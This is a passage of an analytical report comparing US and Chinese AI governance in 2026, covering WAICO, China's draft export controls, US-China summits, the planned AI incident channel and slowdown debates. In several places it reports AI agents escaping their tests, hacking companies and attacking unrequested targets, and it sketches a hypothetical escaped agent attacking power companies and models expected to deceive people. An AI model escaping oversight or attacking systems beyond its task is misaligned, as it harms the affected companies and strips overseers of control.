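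Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Ten days earlier, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he had proposed a fund to pay for skills, data and computing power. WAICO could therefore become a partner of the UN or a rival that sets standards first. Graylin thinks China intends WAICO as a rival but that WAICO's programme fits the UN's well, and recommends that Western countries take part as observers.

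George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that includes Japan, Britain and India. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had not been very successful. Schaefer thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of members. The submissions to the Geneva meeting suggest there is demand. Most non-governmental groups put safety first, but governments put building capacity first, since those with no advanced laboratory have more immediate use for trained staff than for a way to shut AI down.

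### Open source and the October export controls

Xi also presented open source as a form of cooperation. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance who contributed to the same collection as Graylin, considers openness central to all four points. She traces it to 2018, when American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE convinced Chinese leaders that they had to develop core technologies at home while keeping their links to ideas from abroad. Open-weight models are cheap and anyone can adapt them, and Schaefer notes that they give China a chance to make the world depend on its technology.

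Open source is hard to reconcile with the second point, however. Once a company has published a model's weights, neither it nor the government can take them back, so AI "under human control" then means control by whoever downloads it. The chair's statement from the conference is more careful than the speech. It encourages open source "in a responsible manner" (以负责任的方式), subject to intellectual property rights and each company's own choice, and asks the world's leading AI companies to add guardrails to their models.

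By then Beijing was already considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Laboratory leaders told Graylin at the conference that nobody was pressing them to close their models. He thought that either they had not heard about the discussions, the government was divided, or it had narrower restrictions in mind.

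The narrower explanation turned out to fit best. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that added 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They proposed to ban the export of AI for generating malicious code, of models trained on core national data, and of high-performance agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Other advanced models would be restricted. According to the magazine Southern Window (南风窗), a model falls under the restriction if it meets any one of three conditions:

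- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold, but its published weights are exempt because the ministries excluded technology already in the public domain. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also large enough, and it is not exempt because Baidu has kept it closed. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

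This makes more sense as a way to stop foreigners from buying Chinese know-how. A rule meant only to keep dangerous AI under control would be stricter on Kimi K3, which nobody can recall, than on ERNIE, which Baidu can still switch off. Southern Window connects the draft to Manus, a company that built an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators forbade the sale in April 2026. The top-ten condition also suggests a concern with value, because there will always be ten leading models, however safe or dangerous they are. The ban on tools that write malicious code is a safety measure, though, and the commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its reasons.

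The draft doesn't end open source. It is close to what Loke had predicted in the summer: narrow prohibitions and tiers of risk, without a general ban. It is less clear how the draft would affect the next big model, whose weights are not public until the company publishes them. The ministry promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which implies that some releases would need a licence and that the government could block them by refusing it. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

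The draft is harder to reconcile with Xi's objection to stretching the concept of national security. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts defended the draft as necessary for national security, and Southern Window wrote that Chinese AI governance had entered a stage of "technological sovereignty first". The draft doesn't formally contradict Xi, who objected only to overstretching the concept, and the ministry said that it was following international practice and targeting no one. But American officials defend their chip controls in much the same way. Xinhua published *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) five days after the draft came out.

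Trivium China describes Beijing as restricting the spread of its open models abroad just as Washington restricts their spread in the United States. Some American complaints about Chinese AI have little to do with safety. American politicians and companies accuse Chinese developers of illicit "distillation", or training a model on a better model's answers, and policymakers fear for the American economy. In July, after senior American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused them of turning technology and trade into weapons.

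The London scientists' safety argument against open-weight models is stronger. It applies to any country's models, and Kimi K3's escape from a British test makes it more pressing. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, an American model refused to help with the defence, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, did the work instead. A model that helps defenders this readily might also help attackers, but the incident still counts against the view that keeping Chinese models out would make American companies safer.

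### Quoting half a paragraph

MIRI's memo, which came out later in July, shows how quoting a speech can change it. Its first item introduces Xi's speech as a warning that AI "could escape human control". MIRI then joins three separate passages: the measures against loss of control from near the end, the global framework from the fourth point, and the laws, monitoring and emergency systems from the second.

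MIRI's quotation from the second point stops at "always under human control" and leaves out Xi's next sentence, the objection to overstretching national security. MIRI also shortens the sentence on loss of control. The cut, marked with an ellipsis, removes the request for precise regulation. The quoted words are all genuine, but "escape", in MIRI's introduction, goes a little beyond Xi, who asked for measures against loss of control without describing how it might happen.

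An adviser to an American senator who had read only the memo might propose that both countries test advanced models for signs of resisting control and share the results, while the United States kept its limits on chip exports. The adviser would expect Xi to welcome the proposal, but a Chinese negotiator could respond by quoting the sentence missing from the memo and asking for chips.

Graylin heard this kind of answer in Shanghai. The most common request from the people he met was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Several argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it test less thoroughly. These conversations matched the sentence MIRI left out more closely than the ones it quoted.

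Ng and Chan, reporting for the Associated Press, made the opposite choice. They quoted the sentence on national security, gave it a subheading, and did not mention human control or loss of control. They were selecting what was newsworthy rather than arguing a case, but their readers would have taken the speech for a complaint about trade with some offers of training. Xi's second point is about a hundred words long in English, so either account could have printed it in full.

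## The US–China summits and AI talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own account. The White House said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology.

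One agreement followed in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This still leaves room for AI in other parts of nuclear forces. Software could search radar data for incoming missiles and raise the alarm, and a general with ten minutes to respond might feel unable to question the alarm. Sun Chenghao (孙成昊) of Tsinghua CISS considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and wants to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

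The newsletter AI Safety in China collected proposals from Sun and other scholars in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. According to the newsletter, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai (赵海) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to be revived. In February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference.

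### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry said the presidents had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments, but it did not say what the dialogue would cover. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called upcoming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal hackers. Only the American account named a risk, and neither government had to accept blame for it.

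China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng (谢锋), had hinted at a wider agenda before the summit. He wanted the two countries to "race to the top" on safety and to "check brakes before setting off". Drivers check their brakes because they intend to drive, so he was asking for precautions rather than a slowdown.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) begins with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear arms control, strategic stability means neither side would gain by striking first. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, wanted to extend the idea to AI. It warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world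 towards effective rules. Neither government's account of the summit went nearly this far.

Reactions to the new dialogue were hopeful but cautious. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

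### New York and Washington in September

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations that also covered AI. The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the mood and principles of the trade talks, but on AI it says only that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

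*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. In Geneva, national security officials had led the American side and diplomats had led the Chinese side. In New York, economic officials led both sides, which made it easier to bargain over AI safety and trade together.

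Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later, and he and Trump talked for about 90 minutes on 24 September. After the visit both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are almost identical.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
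| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments confirm the dialogue and the channel. Neither passage names a particular risk or mentions human control, which Xi had raised in the meeting. Officials had already agreed in May to set up this dialogue. The word "next" suggests that they now counted the New York exchange as the first.

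CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications. It found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that by 28 September, three days after the visit ended, Beijing was calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. This wording presents the talks as a way to advance the technology more than to restrain it.

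### One technology, two names

"Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general, which he introduced because he disliked the word "AI". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses the term, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology that.

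Beijing's own announcement does not support this. The State Council wrote "AI" every time, and so did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). In November the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) put the Chinese word for superintelligence, 超级智能, in quotation marks in the headline of *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), then summarised what Bessent wanted to manage as "AI risks" (AI风险). Xi may have accepted the word out of politeness to his host, or the White House may have taken silence for agreement.

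Officials on both sides know that they are discussing the same technology, so the two names should do little harm in the talks. They are more likely to mislead the public. In both languages "superintelligence" already meant an AI far cleverer than people, the kind that Zeng Yi warns about. Someone who sees a headline about a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could easily think that the two governments have begun to negotiate about such machines. The governments have actually agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, which could mean anything from deepfakes to data centres.

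The names could also give a government a weak excuse for not reporting an incident. If a fairly ordinary American model damaged a Chinese bank's records, an American lawyer could take "SI" in its older sense and argue that the model was not intelligent enough for this to count as an "SI incident". The term "AI incident" would leave no room for this argument. The argument is weak because the Trump administration itself uses "SI" for AI of every kind.

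The disagreement about the name is also a reason to treat the other summit reports with care. Washington is the source for what Xi conceded on the name. The most cooperative private remarks attributed to Trump come from the Chinese foreign ministry, which says he told Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. Stan (2026) points out in *‘Always under human control’* that the White House had published no account of the meeting by the next morning.

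### "Under human control" and "exactly where it is"

In public, the two presidents seemed to want opposite things. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Two days earlier, he had told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

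The Chinese text of Xi's private remarks, in a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, is a little different from the official English. It differs in two places:

- Where the English has "AI must be kept under human control", the Chinese has 管控 (*guankong*), "management and control". Chinese officials use the same word for managing disputes, and Ambassador Xie used it in November when he spoke of managing differences (管控分歧) with the United States. It suggests supervision by an authority more than an engineer with an off switch.
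- Where the English has "draw on each other's strengths", the Chinese has 各展所长, which is closer to "each develop its own strengths". The English suggests an exchange between the two countries, but the Chinese does not.

After the remark about strengths, Xi said that the two countries should not guard against each other (相互设防), which would probably make a Chinese reader think of American chip controls. As in Shanghai, he combined a call for human control with a complaint about restrictions, so an American negotiator who welcomed the call would soon hear the complaint as well.

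Trump was wrong to say that China's position was the same as his, but the two were closer in practice than they sounded. Xi called for human control of AI but proposed no limit on what companies may build, no test that a model must pass and no inspections, so his call committed China to very little. Trump, who had called fears about AI a hoax, still accepted a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. They differed most clearly over international institutions. Xi wants a framework in which the UN plays an important role, while Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

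They also differ on what governments should do at home. Relying on the Department of Justice means prosecuting people after they have caused harm, which may deter fraudsters but comes too late for an irreversible accident. Chinese regulators issue more rules in advance, such as those on labelling and AI companions, though few of these deal with a machine that resists its operators.

### Shenzhen in November

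The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Nine days earlier, in a speech in New York, Bessent had given the fullest official agenda so far. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

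Ambassador Xie spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix reported that he called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and quoted a saying that the future is bright but the road has twists and turns. Phoenix also mentioned Bessent's interest in model testing and a channel for reporting risks, but left out his remark about human judgement, the part closest to Xi's own language.

In Shenzhen the leaders again disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm mood, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but says the big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department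 had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

The main result on AI concerned weapons. On 20 November Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed on the need for human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

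- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different promises. If a drone in an ongoing war picked out a truck and destroyed it without human approval, the strike would break the first promise. It would probably not break the other two, because hitting one truck is hardly a major action and a human had launched the operation days earlier. The first promise covers far more than the others, but even under it the machine makes the decision and people are only "involved". Biden and Xi used a stronger word in 2024, when they spoke of human "control" over the use of nuclear weapons.

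Beijing has reasons to support some version of this. Its defence ministry had already warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. But the promise has three possible meanings, and choosing between them requires a written text, or at least a Chinese account for comparison. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that needs human permission and one that does not may be a few lines of software.

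### The November round and the incident channel

It is unclear whether officials held the round of AI talks planned for November. Bessent spoke as if the Shenzhen summit would count as that round, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But the two leaders are very unlikely to have compared testing methods themselves, and a separate meeting of specialists would have been a much better sign that the dialogue was working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

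The incident channel is similarly uncertain. In September, Berkowitz found that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish the channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

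These details will decide whether the channel is useful. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and starts breaking into the computers of American power companies. American analysts see an attack coming from China. A Chinese official calls Washington to explain that it is an accident and that the company is shutting the agent down.

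The call helps only if the Americans believe it, and a government that was attacking would have good reason to make the same call. To convince them, the Chinese official would have to share evidence, such as records of what the agent did and proof that it had stopped. That could reveal how capable the model is and how the company lost control of it. The official also might not yet know about the escape, unless Chinese companies have to report such incidents to the government quickly. The same problems would arise if the agent were American.

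The summer's escapes by OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 show how hard it is to set a threshold for using a US–China channel. Neither was an attack on the other country, so a channel limited to national security threats might not have been used to report either. Yet reports of both would have been useful, because laboratories in both countries build similar agents.

### Why misuse became the easiest subject

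In 2024 the Americans had used "misuse" partly as an accusation against China. By May 2026 Bessent was using much the same idea to describe a common enemy. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 had also put attacks by non-state groups first. In September Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (滥用恶用), though he did not say by whom.

As with the London statement, the subject suits both governments because neither has to accept blame. Neither has to give up a weapon, and they can take useful steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or warning each other about a hacking tool, without mutual inspections. Talks on loss of control would be more awkward because the danger comes from each country's best companies, and the obvious remedy is to restrain them.

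The American side seems to have done more than the Chinese to keep loss of control in the background. The experts AI Safety in China quoted in May were willing to discuss it. Sun listed loss of control over agents among the risks that cross borders, and Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红) of Fudan University included it among the high-risk subjects the talks should concentrate on. A dialogue about "risks" could include it, but neither government mentioned it in its account of what they had agreed in Beijing or Washington. Bessent came closer to the subject in November, with his interest in testing models and keeping human judgement in command.

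Misuse is an awkward subject for the two governments, however. A plan to keep powerful models from terrorists has to deal with open-weight models, and many of the best of those are Chinese. Bessent came close to raising this problem the day after the Shenzhen meeting, when he said that a lead for American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China has long complained about governments that use a lead in AI to interfere in other countries' affairs, and Xi's phrase "misuse and abuse" could cover that as well.

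### Can the two sides trust each other?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, does not expect China to negotiate in good faith in these talks. There is evidence for that view. Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to protest American restrictions, and in Washington Xi again linked cooperation on AI to the two countries not guarding against each other. China could keep talking about safety in the hope of getting better chips, while its companies catch up. The official Chinese accounts of the talks have been brief and mention almost nothing that China would have to do.

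Chinese commentators suspect the Americans of much the same thing. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after the Shanghai conference in July. They expected more controls on Chinese AI to follow, and the new chip rules issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting probably seemed to confirm this. But bargaining for advantage does not by itself show bad faith, since governments often want to make the world safer and also get a better deal for themselves.

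The Chinese scholars who favour talks ask for little trust. Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and proposes narrow projects where the two countries' interests overlap. Officials could compare ways of testing models, rehearse their response to an AI accident together, agree on what their terms mean and tell each other about incidents. Agreeing on terms may be the most useful of these for the effort involved, because *anquan* and *kekong* have so many meanings.

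Cai supports cooperation on three conditions. It must be reciprocal, and China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment rules that the United States had written alone. It must keep to high-risk subjects, so that "AI security" does not become a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. And it must be open to developing countries, so that a few technological powers do not control it. The second condition is the hardest for Washington to accept, because the Americans regard some of those restrictions as safety measures. The third conflicts with Kratsios's rejection of anything like global governance.

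Whether China is acting in good faith matters more for some agreements than for others. If China abused the incident channel, the Americans could ignore its messages and lose little. Exchanging test methods is riskier, because a good test for whether a model can help someone build a weapon also shows the model's developers what it can do. The promise on military AI would need the most trust, since neither side could easily see the other breaking it. Someone who shares McGuire's view could therefore still support the channel, while even those who think Beijing is sincere should want the military promise in writing.

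The channel could also provide some evidence about motives. If a Chinese company lost control of an agent and Beijing reported it before the Americans found out, that would be stronger evidence than another speech about human control. A report from Washington of an escape from an American laboratory would be just as informative.

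## Chinese and English-language framings compared

American officials who talk to China about AI represent a country at least as divided over the technology as China is. In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for slower development, his main rivals supported him, and the president dismissed their concerns as a hoax.

### Pausing, pacing and winning

ITPro headlined its report on the March 2023 pause letter *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Here "out-of-control" describes the development of AI, so it covers reckless companies as well as machines that people cannot control. The Chinese word *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") is ambiguous in much the same way.

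Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It named no cause, culprit or remedy, which probably made it easier for the heads of rival AI companies to sign it alongside Zeng Yi. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people backed a more specific appeal in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

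In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. According to the statement, most of which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

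Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the game theory problem in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. It also reports a small exception: after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked at least two companies, chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

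Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

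Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he called it infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

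*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump responded to the September essay with "Whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using rules to protect an established company from newer rivals. Sacks told companies frightened of their own models to slow down without waiting for permission. In June, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and thought overregulation could lose it.

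Trump's government has intervened more than this suggests. In June 2026 Trump let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, but that same month the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export-control law, since Congress had passed no AI safety law. The ban came close to the kind of shutdown of a dangerous AI that journalists like to imagine Beijing ordering.

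Other Americans want a slowdown but disagree about who should run it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws trust the companies more. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they urged the companies to slow down together, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

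Amodei and Sacks disagree about regulation, but both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Chinese experts who followed their dispute concluded, with some evidence, that both wanted to contain China.

### Rebellion and other fears in English-language fiction

Films such as *The Terminator* have given English-language fiction a reputation for rebellious machines. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge researchers, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each paired with a fear:

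- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their identity or humanity in the process.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming useless.
- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that they will no longer need one another.
- They hope that AI will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn on them.

Cave and Dihal pair four hopes about AI with four fears, only one of which is rebellion, and argue that control connects each hope to its fear. A servant who does all the work, for example, is pleasant while the master is in charge but frightening once the servant no longer needs a master.

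All four appear in Chinese fiction too. Hao Jingfang's citizens have chips that dampen their emotions, the 550 computers replace industrial workers, Wei Yahua's scientist becomes unfit for human company, and MOSS turns on the people it serves. The categories are broad enough to fit almost any story about AI, so this is weak evidence that the two literatures are alike. But the ending of *The First Order* fits them badly, because its AI, Zero, wins complete power over humanity and then gives it up.

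### The two sides in a table

Each cell in the two middle columns contains one case, which does not stand for a whole country.

| Question | A Chinese case | An English-language case | What the two sides share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger come from? | The security minister, Chen Yixin, worries most about social disorder | Amodei fears swarms of misaligned agents | TC260 warns of disobedient agents too; a Wuhan taxi company and Karpf both blame companies' pursuit of money |
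| Who should control AI? | Regulators forbid virtual partners for minors | Sacks leaves decisions to companies | The White House also used state power when it banned two models |
| Should development slow down? | Xi wants AI to run fast and steadily, like a fine horse | The pause letter asked for a six-month halt | Neither government wants a slowdown; Zeng signed the pause letter |
| What does cooperation mean? | WAICO's members want help in catching up | Amodei wants coordination on safety while chip controls stay in place | Both governments accepted a channel for AI incidents |
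| How does fiction end? | Zero gives up its power | An astronaut disconnects HAL in *2001* | Both have stories in which a man destroys the computer and stories in which people and machines become close |

Choosing different examples would reverse some of these contrasts. Andrew Yao expects intelligent models to deceive people, while Jensen Huang, who heads the American chip company Nvidia, calls the risks overblown. A comparison of those two alone would suggest that China is more worried than the United States.

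The US and Chinese governments sounded similar when they reacted to Amodei's September essay, but their reasons were almost opposite. Trump used the word "hoax", and China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" at about the same time. Trump thought a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead, while Beijing objected to Amodei's plan to keep that lead by restricting China's access to chips.

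Xinhua also gave Chinese readers a narrower version of the essay's warning. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to "the United States and the world" (quoted in Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) mentions only risks to American national security. The omission makes Amodei sound more like a lobbyist for his country and less worried about everyone else.

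### News stories and policy documents

Larger samples are a check on hand-picked cases. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000 turned up in the same search but were about something else. Piper and Pearman used two language models to state the moral of each story in a sentence, reduce it to a few keywords and classify the story's tone. People who checked a sample of the keywords found most of them relevant.

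The morals of North American news stories about AI were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and less often about development, prosperity or cooperation. A cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points more likely in North America than elsewhere, but the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for the tone of the articles. They estimated that 33% of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. The North American share was higher, at 41%, for stories about other subjects.

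The Chinese outlets in the sample publish in English, largely for foreigners, so these results reveal little about what people in China read. The sample also ends two years before AI agents escaped from their tests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, cites a study of Chinese state-aligned media by Van Noort (2024), which found national pride and optimism but almost no mention of risk. State media have since changed somewhat, as the OpenClaw warnings show. American newspapers have also changed since a 2019 analysis, cited in the same review, found that productivity and profit were the main theme in 399 articles from three of them.

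Official documents are a better guide to what negotiators might agree on. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, mostly from governments or companies, which the researchers read in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance, and two researchers independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic.

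| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; the system is unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Bias, opaque models, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on data and computing power |

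The agreement is strongest on matters few people would dispute, such as the need for reliable software. The weak agreement on disclosure is more worrying, because an incident channel is useless if neither side discloses incidents.

The study is already dated. Siddiqui and colleagues gathered the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that Trump later revoked. They found some Chinese concern about AI evading human control, but much more discussion of it in the United States. The two governments' stated positions have nearly reversed since then. TC260 has made agents going out of control a central concern, while an American president has said that robots are not going to take over the world.

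### Tradition, upheaval or censorship?

People in China sound more hopeful about AI than Americans do. The usual explanations are cultural tradition, the experience of rapid growth and upheaval, and political control of speech.

If tradition were the main cause of the difference, the difference should be old, slow to change, visible in fiction as well as polls, and shared by people of Chinese descent abroad. Students of East Asian heritage in Canada did look forward to talking to chatbots more than their classmates did. But in Chinese cities, optimism about AI fell between 2019 and 2023, which is very fast for a change in tradition. Zeng Yi and Zhao Tingyang share a culture but disagree about whether a self-aware machine would be a friend or a threat. Indian and Middle Eastern news outlets were also about as positive as the Chinese ones in Piper and Pearman's sample, so any explanation has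 to account for North American pessimism as well as Chinese optimism.

Qian's "last bus" essay in Asterisk makes the case for growth and upheaval. If it is right, we should expect people to rush to adopt AI and have little interest in slowing it down. Qian notes that Americans who call for a pause believe someone can still steer the change, a choice Chinese workers did not have in the 1990s. A saying that Mao adapted from Stalin, 落后就要挨打 ("those who fall behind get beaten"), applies the same lesson to the whole nation.

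The queues for OpenClaw fit this explanation well. But Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" expresses much the same fear, so the fear does not come only from experiences like those in Shenyang's factories. Helplessness is not peculiar to China either. When Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public for *"Scary Robots"* (2019), respondents felt they had no control over how AI developed, yet only two of the eight visions of the future they considered made them more excited than concerned. Believing that nobody can stop a technology is evidently not enough to make people like it. The explanation also needs China's decades of growth, in which new technology visibly improved many people's lives.

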